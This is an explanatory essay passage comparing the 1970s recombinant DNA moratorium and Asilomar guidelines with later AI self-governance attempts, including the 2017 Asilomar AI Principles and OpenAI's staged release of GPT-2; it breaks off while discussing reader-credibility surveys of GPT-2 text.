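# Attempts to carry Asilomar-style self-governance over to artificial intelligence

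## What did the biologists at Asilomar do, and what made their rules hold?

Self-governance means rules that members of a research field or industry set for themselves without a legal duty to do so. The standard historical model for self-governance in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from molecular biology. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain genetic experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. In 1976 the main American funder of biomedical research made stricter rules of the same kind a condition of its grants. AI researchers and companies have tried several times to do something similar, from principles drafted at the same conference centre in 2017 to a slowdown that rival companies endorsed in September 2026.

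The biologists worried that organisms might escape from a laboratory. The AI attempts mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, and what happens to their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. In both fields, a moratorium is an agreed, temporary halt to a defined kind of work, and binding restraint is a limit that someone has the power to impose on a person or company that would rather ignore it. The biologists moved from a moratorium to binding restraint by a route that AI researchers have not had.

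### The letter of July 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. Bacteria carrying this DNA copy it as they divide, so a laboratory can produce many copies of a chosen gene and sometimes get the bacteria to make the gene's product, such as insulin.

The concern began with *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used, because it also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, on 28 June according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted others, found he could not be certain that his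 staff were safe, and shelved the experiment.

In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Doogab Yi (2025) shows that the pause in Berg's group left an opening for Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco. They used non-viral DNA, and the law eventually recognised them as the inventors of the technique. When Boyer described their results at a conference in June 1973, the method was so simple that the audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

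His committee's answer appeared in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- building new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have;
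- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The letter asked only that people think carefully before doing a wider class of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

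Nobody could enforce any of this. *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, found that everyone complied anyway, including people who disagreed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. Grace supports this strong claim by quoting Berg, who had some stake in it. But Yi, who covers a later breach of the rules in detail, describes none from these months.

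It helped that the request was narrow. Grace reports that the committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly to make others more likely to accept it. The halt also covered only experiments. Four months into it, in November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer.

### From a halt to levels of containment

The Asilomar meeting opened on 24 February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists attending alongside the scientists. Its main purpose was to decide whether to lift the moratorium, and on what terms.

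The organisers expected no agreement and planned to present the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA research harmed anyone. By Grace's account, the talk scared the audience and pushed them towards producing something the next day. The participants then insisted on a vote and overwhelmingly backed the recommendations. Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, were among the few opponents, though both had signed the 1974 letter.

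A sliding scale of precautions replaced the halt. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) held that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they described four levels of containment.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
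| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes, where the result should be no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Work with some probability of creating a harmful organism, such as putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, and host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
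| High | Work where the harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The weakened hosts were the part of the scheme that most encouraged the participants. If the foreign DNA can survive only in a crippled strain of bacterium, an escape matters much less, and the safety of the experiment no longer hangs on everybody's laboratory manners. (The crippled strains later proved hardier than their makers had believed, as Grace notes.)

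In addition to the four levels, the statement listed three kinds of experiment that nobody should do yet: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose product might harm people, animals or plants. It said that precautions should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. Until national bodies wrote their own codes, the statement was only advice that individual scientists were urged to use as a guide.

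### How advice became a condition of money

Turning the advice into rules took another sixteen months. An NIH committee drafted three versions. Fredrickson, who had become the agency's director in 1975, then insisted on a public hearing before adopting any of them, which many of the scientists resented.

The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976 and applied from that day to research in NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). NIH said it would send copies to all of them, about 25,000 in number. The rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. They graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and graded the bacteria on a separate scale, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

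NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withdraw support from anyone who ignored them. The guidelines were not regulations, and no court could fine a biologist for breaking them. Later in 1976, the other federal agencies that funded such research agreed to apply the same terms. Judith Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that although no statute backed the rules, an agency can enforce compliance among people who take its money.

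The central question for anyone who wants to copy the biologists is whether they needed that leverage, and the best evidence comes from Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Fredrickson explained why he could not wait for an environmental review before issuing the rules. The voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists", he wrote, and opponents in various towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. He was defending his own decision, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that conscience alone kept scientists to the rules. The perfect compliance of 1974 covered a few experiments for seven months, with a meeting already promised at the end. A year after the meeting, with the rules still voluntary, compliance was weakening.

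Grant conditions did not ensure full compliance either. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the scientists there discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

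### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. The US government's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* acknowledges that no statute allowed the government to make such institutions comply. It could instead offer faster handling of patent applications to those who certified that they followed the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to obey. That looks like a mistake, since Johnson, writing at the time, describes industry's compliance as voluntary.

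Most companies complied with the NIH committee's recommendations, and David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every one of them. Grace attributes this to social pressure, companies' strong incentives to follow the rules, and their having more money to spend on safety than universities did.

Another way to comply was to choose work that the rules did not cover. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in April 1976, wanted to make human insulin. Cloning the natural gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer was reluctant to work in one, so he commissioned chemists to build an artificial gene, which fell outside the guidelines. Some would call this evasion. One can also see it as the rules working as intended, because they existed to guard against unknown viral fragments that natural DNA might carry, and a synthetic gene carried none.

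Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to close the gap, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law.

One city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did legislate. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for the riskier experiments, and the city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later added another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It also handed the question to a review board of seven residents. According to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, they included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had any experience of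 biological research. The board met twice a week for four months, heard both sides much as a jury would, and recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions.

The council turned this into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them, so private companies were now bound too. It banned anything that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, set a fine of $200 a day, and allowed the health commissioner to close an offending laboratory. When the city extended its rules in 1981, Councillor Saundra Graham defended them by telling The Harvard Crimson, in *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, that no one could leave private industry to regulate itself. The industry stayed in Cambridge, where Cambridge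 Day now counts 130 biotechnology companies with permits. The official who chairs the city's biosafety committee, who is not a neutral party, thinks the settled rules helped attract them.

The federal rules loosened as the evidence came in. A revision that took effect at the start of 1979 exempted many experiments, and two more in 1980 lowered the containment requirements again. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80 per cent of studies used. By then Baltimore and a colleague had proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH committee declined, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The rules are still mandatory for those institutions. NIH (2002) reminded them that if they took its money for any recombinant DNA research, their privately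 funded projects had to comply too.

### What the episode proves

Berg thought Asilomar showed that scientists can govern themselves and gain by doing so. He told Grace that the biologists, by drawing attention to dangers in their own work in front of reporters and accepting strict limits on it, won a degree of public trust they would never have had if someone else had raised the alarm. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall still take this view in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), calling the guidelines a remarkable success while granting that the original fears were greatly overstated.

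Historians have been more critical, starting with the agenda. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. The organisers did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controls research. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 history Grace quotes at length, objected that the participants assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and misuse. One working group dissented from the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Krimsky suspected that they wanted to appear united because visible disagreement might invite outsiders to take control.

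The participants' silence on weapons looks worse in hindsight. Berg said they had no control over germ warfare, and that a 1972 treaty already banned it. But according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Soviet Union was then planning secret weapons work with the new methods, and the three respected scientists it sent to Asilomar hid their links to that effort.

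Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. She argues that the meeting's most important effect was to establish the view that the problems were technical and that biomedical researchers therefore belonged at the centre of policy. That view suited leading scientists and industry, and the controls then weakened until little was left. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise sees the legacy of 1975 as an approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

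Hardly anyone disputes that the scientists wanted to head off legislation. Grace found that attendees and critics agree on this but differ over whether it matters. The motive did some good if fear of Congress made biologists careful and left them with rules that could be relaxed as soon as the evidence allowed. Krimsky and Wright object that the people who stood to gain from the research also decided which of its dangers counted. Decades of this work have produced no new epidemic, which supports Berg on laboratory accidents, the subject the meeting did take up. That record doesn't show that the process was sound, however, because nobody found out how it would have handled a real danger.

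Grace came to a similar view after interviewing Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church, who was not at the meeting. She concluded that the feared dangers were immediate, arising from experiments already planned, and turned out to be almost non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known that in 1975. The conference improved general laboratory safety, which had slipped as people from other fields entered without training in how to handle microbes. It plausibly averted regulation, but Grace left open whether that was good for anyone besides the scientists.

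Grace was unsure whether the same biologists would have shut down a large part of their field if it had looked dangerous but the proof had been weak. Researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, whose telephone call began the process, said he would probably have rationalised his worry away if his own work had been at stake. Grace called the funders' cooperation plausibly quite important for enforcement, but added that the moratorium had held without it.

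### Three tests

"Asilomar" can therefore mean a voluntary halt, a set of recommendations or a condition of funding, and people who call for an Asilomar for AI do not always say which they want. Three tests help distinguish these efforts.

One test of self-governance is whether anyone refrained from something they would otherwise have done, so a promise to carry on as before does not count. Berg's group passes because it gave up a specific experiment it was ready to do, and it lost the lead in gene cloning as a result.

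In 1974 nobody could compel a biologist to follow the letter. Nobody refused, but a biologist who did would have faced nothing worse than disapproval. From June 1976 a biologist who refused risked losing a grant, and from February 1977 one working in the city of Cambridge also risked losing the laboratory.

In judging whether the restraint lasted, the reason it ended matters as much as the date. The moratorium stopped after seven months because the meeting it was meant to precede had taken place, and the guidelines were cut back because experiments kept turning out to be harmless. Neither failed in the way a rule does when it lapses because a competitor pulls ahead or because following it starts to cost money.

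## What did the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles oblige anyone to do?

The 23 Asilomar AI Principles placed no legal duty on anyone, as the organisers of the conference that produced them acknowledged. Thousands of people signed them, including Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the businessman Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the conference in January 2017 at the centre where the biologists had met. AI researchers had also met there eight years earlier with the biologists' meeting in mind, and had left largely unworried.

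### The meetings of 2009 and 2015

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, one of the panel's tasks was to consider whether research guidelines would be worthwhile. The members talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), gave two reasons for the venue: it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and it recalled the biologists' sense of responsibility. They added that the resemblance ended there, because the biologists had needed to respond urgently to new discoveries, with a moratorium in force, while AI researchers openly admitted that progress in their own field had been rather disappointing.

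The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group of members suggested telling the public why scientists were so comfortable about these risks. The panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and on more immediate problems such as privacy and malicious software that learns. The chairs' interim report proposed topics for study but no rules.

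By January 2015 opinion had shifted. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from that year, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings alarmist, partly because they came from outside the field. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

The Future of Life Institute had just brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. The institute kept the press out, and nobody could pass on what a speaker had said without permission. An open letter followed, and more than 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The total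 eventually passed 11,000. In the letter, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want, but did not offer to stop or delay anything.

The letter did have one traceable effect. Four days later, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out its recommendations, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Grant recipients presented their progress at a two-day workshop just before the 2017 conference. The speakers included Katja Grace, who had by then written her study of what the biologists did in 1975.

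### How the conference settled on 23 principles

The conference ran for two and a half days, from 6 to 8 January 2017. The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) has about 160 names, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the Google co-founder Larry Page, and Musk. If principles could restrain the people who would go on to build frontier models, the conference was a good place to agree on them.

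The 2017 Asilomar conference was less suited to reaching an international agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that most participants were American or European. Some had good connections to their own governments, but they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

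According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers started well before the conference by reading existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. They compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, shortened the list by looking for overlaps, then surveyed the invitees and revised it heavily in response. At the conference, small groups went through the candidate principles, improved some, added several and in a few cases wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees about every version and kept the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

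Alexander thought most of the candidate principles discussed in the small groups were "generic platitudes", and compared the sight of brilliant people debating them to the hallucinations of someone in a sensory deprivation tank. A philosopher calmly led Alexander's table to what seemed the obvious answers, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

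Each principle needed 90 per cent support, so if all 160 or so people voted, 17 of them could block it. Far more than 17 worked for companies or laboratories that were building AI. A rule that would have burdened those employers had little chance unless they welcomed it. The institute's account does not identify the proposed principles that fell short, so it does not show whether the attendees rejected anything stricter.

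Principle 19, on "capability caution", shows the kind of wording that could win enough support to survive. It advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. Two computer scientists who signed the principles interpreted this one differently. Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI imaginable. Dan Weld agreed with it because he thought a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming soon. He thought that fear was a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

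### What a signatory would have had to do

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. Five concern research: its goal, its funding, links with policymakers, a culture of trust, and avoiding races. Thirteen concern ethics and values, among them safety, privacy, responsibility, human control and shared benefits. The last five concern longer-term issues such as catastrophic risk and superintelligence. Only three principles (numbers 13, 21 and 22) use the word "must", and nearly all the others use "should".

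Four principles bear directly on restraint.

| Principle | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | By when | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams developing AI systems | Cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards | No date | Nobody |
| 18, AI Arms Race | Not stated, though in practice governments and arms makers | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | No date | Nobody |
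| 21, Risks | Not stated | Plan for risks, above all catastrophic ones, and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact | No date | Nobody |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Not stated | Apply strict safety and control measures to AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could run fast | No date | Nobody |

Principle 5 comes closest to specifying who could violate it, but it presupposes safety standards without identifying any. Alexander reported the reasoning of political scientists at the conference: if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a great deal, both will probably skip the safety tests. They concluded that preventing this requires regulation within a country and cooperation between countries. The drafters included cooperation in the principle but not regulation.

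Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that cooperation would be hard because AI had no single community. The field drew on programmers, roboticists, statisticians and others, who had no common training and no licence to lose. Doctors and lawyers can have enforceable codes of ethics because everyone knows who belongs to those professions, whereas, Lin said, "anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer".

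Most of the people who would have had to comply with principle 18, which said that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided, had not signed it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had, said the arms race was already under way, and pointed to television pictures of drone swarms that the American military was testing. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a pledge that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, which more than 5,200 people and organisations signed. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and United Nations officials were still calling on governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

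Principle 21 calls for efforts to plan for and mitigate AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and Lin singled out the word "commensurate". Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin imagined a risk to everyone on Earth with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. With about 7.5 billion people alive at the time, the expected loss would be 75 lives, which might justify a modest safety budget. Someone who also counted all the people who would never be born would get a vastly larger figure, which might justify almost any precaution. Either person could claim to be following the principle. So could a company that put the probability at zero and did nothing, since no one else was responsible for estimating it.

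Principle 22 has the strongest wording. It covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with decreasing human involvement. This is close to the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel had doubted. Eight years later, at least nine in ten of a differently chosen group agreed that such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The drafters did not specify which measures would be strict enough. They also limited the principle to systems "designed" to improve themselves, so a company whose models happened to write much of the code for their successors could argue that it did not apply. Frontier laboratories had to face that question in earnest in 2026.

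The biologists' 1975 statement identified experiments that researchers should not do, but none of the 23 AI principles identifies an experiment, a type of model or a level of capability that anyone should postpone. Only principle 8 mentions someone who might do any checking, a "competent human authority" able to audit the explanation when an AI system takes part in a court's decision.

### Signatures, a resolution and many more lists

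GeekWire, a technology news site, counted more than 800 signatures in its first report, and by the end of January 2017 CSER put the number above 1,500. By June 2023, 5,720 people had signed, of whom 1,797 were AI and robotics researchers. Besides Hassabis and Musk, the signatories included Stephen Hawking, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jeff Dean of Google, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. They signed as individuals by adding their names to a web page, and did not have to report back afterwards.

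The principles won their most official support in California, where Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced the state legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) in April. The resolution passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August. It expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy on it. Kiley said this would help reinforce California's competitive edge. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the resolution a historic show of support, but also stated that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

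Five years later another assemblyman tried again with an almost identical resolution, California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). No organisation had registered support or opposition, and the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none, but it then stalled in the Senate. The committee's analysis also lists four bills from the same session that would have required the state to act or put duties on people who use AI. In July 2023 two of them were stuck in committee, one had been put off to the following year and one was waiting for a hearing. Legislators evidently found it easier to endorse values than to agree on duties, although nothing suggests that the resolution held the bills back.

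Other organisations were meanwhile writing their own principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) compared 27 sets, listing Asilomar first. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 117 such documents from 2015 to 2020, with more from private companies than from any other kind of organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its own set as formative for many of these later efforts.

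The Asilomar list plausibly influenced later ones, but similar wording does not prove it. Lin signed the list because he saw it as a distillation of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. Later lists may resemble it because their writers read it, or because they drew on the same proposals.

There is much less evidence of influence on conduct. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the research literature, found recent studies reporting that AI ethics guidelines were neither effective nor adopted in practice, though developers did attend to some familiar matters such as documentation. That finding covers guidelines in general. For the Asilomar principles, the institute supports its claims of influence with endorsements and later documents. It gives no example of a signatory dropping or delaying a project, so the principles fail the test that Berg's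 group met by shelving its own experiment.

The conference probably also led more researchers to work openly on AI safety. Alexander described a well-received talk about "breaking the taboo" on the subject, which included the story of a young researcher who hid his study of it from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. At Asilomar such people heard famous colleagues applaud the subject and talk about the grants they had won. This encouragement gave them no reason to hold back on making AI more capable.

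### Who was in the room

Critics object to how the institute produced the principles as much as to their content. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute copied the worst features of the biologists' model. In their view, the invitation-only meeting let a small group set the agenda, kept the public out, and strengthened industry's control over how society governs AI. They identify that agenda as longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also find the text evasive. Principle 12, for instance, gives people rights over the data they generate but does not cover data that others collect about them.

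In 2000, 25 years after the original Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, many of its organisers took part in a meeting on whether its approach still suited new technologies. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants concluded that it did not, because opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and scientists' commercial conflicts of interest undermined their claim to govern themselves. They thought any future version should include a wider range of people. Commercial interests in AI were at least as large in 2017, and Musk, who had companies in the field, helped to pay for that year's conference, spoke at it and signed the principles.

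Some of the critique goes too far. Blue and Hogan describe much of the programme as concerned with ways to get round regulation, but the session on law asked how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. Its panels included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on the institute's list. Still, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues likewise judged in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) that the participants came mainly from academia and industry. The biologists had argued in front of reporters, whereas the 2017 organisers discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what, though they later posted many of the talks with the speakers' permission.

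Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting, was not invited in 2017 and refused to sign. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) gives more practical reasons than those of Blue and Hogan. Hibbard argued that because people disagree about values, someone has to decide what "human values" or a healthy society means, and under the principles the public would have to trust "technology elites" to do it. He wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked. To catch those who refused, he proposed that governments look for large AI systems by their consumption of processors, network capacity and electricity. All four principles on restraint lack such a checking mechanism. Hibbard thought that he or his co-authors could have argued for a strong transparency principle had the organisers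 invited them, though they might have lost the vote.

It is harder to tell whether the format strengthened industry's hold. The large number of company documents that followed is consistent with the idea that principles became an easy way to look responsible. A stronger conclusion would require an example of a law or regulation that failed because legislators thought the principles made it unnecessary, and the Californian record contains none.

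### The case for starting with shared language

The organisers wanted only "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". On this view, the principles should not be faulted for lacking penalties, because people cannot agree on limits before they agree that there is a danger, and in 2009 leading researchers had not agreed that there was one. Jessica Cussins, who worked on policy at the institute, made a similar case for the Californian resolution. She said AI needed new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics", and that the endorsement helped to build a framework of values that researchers and policymakers could share.

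Alexander's notes lend this some support. He thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, though "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Even an exaggerated consensus can be useful if people later hold one another to it. The institute tried to do that in March 2023, when it quoted principle 20 in its letter calling for a six-month pause and complained that AI developers were not living up to it.

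Lin rightly called norms "much better than nothing" and said they might postpone a disaster, but he warned that anyone who relied on them as the main defence would run into trouble. The organisers can also be faulted for planning no second step, whereas the biologists' equally voluntary letter of 1974 had set out what was to follow.

The Future of Life Institute has since changed its methods. In February 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark said that people's safety must not depend on a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to put red lines into law, according to the institute. The next month it joined a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups in publishing a new set of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Hardin (2026) announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers,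 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and several parents' groups. Almost none of these constituencies had been at Asilomar. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments decide the pace.

The older format, a set of principles, is still in use, however. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the king and a group of technology leaders presented another set on 4 December 2026, this time to head off "existential risks".

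## Did releasing GPT-2 in stages hold anything back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. For about six months, nobody outside a few laboratories could download a model of comparable strength. Then two master's students published a replica, and OpenAI released the original less than three months later. OpenAI had still postponed a specific piece of work, which the Asilomar principles did not call for. Two of the people behind the announcement, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, had attended the 2017 conference.

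### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

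OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for disinformation within "one or two years" and that OpenAI was trying to get ahead of the problem.

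OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could build the same thing and publish it, but that withholding the model would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to talk. The biologists' letter of 1974 also concerned a danger that nobody had demonstrated, but its signatories asked everyone in the field to stop, while OpenAI restrained only itself.

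In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release". A developer using this approach releases a model in steps, publishing larger versions or giving more people access each time, and watches for misuse between steps.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside | Readers' credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text | Not surveyed |
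| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples of text from each of the four sizes under each of two settings, a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Template contract for sharing models privately, first version of a report on the release | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, final version of the report | 6.91 |

Synced (2019) dates the final release. OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the same models.

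### What the delay let OpenAI measure

Between stages, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger models, under contract or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI and these partners found about readers, detectors and misuse.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch surveyed readers on how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. For the first survey, they picked the most readable samples by hand. People found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. For the second survey, each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence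 of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and nobody selected among them by hand. For each model, 200 people rated one story apiece for clarity, accuracy and believability, which produced the scores in the table.

Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one objected to a mention of "2 long and bitter nuclear wars" between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none said they suspected that a machine had written it.

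The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the last one. A model does add little danger if its near-equal is already public, but a company that divides its releases finely enough will never face a step that looks dangerous. The big jump in the second survey was from 355 million parameters to 774 million, and Kreps and McCain wrote up that survey in October, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million model. In the August post announcing that release, OpenAI said that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

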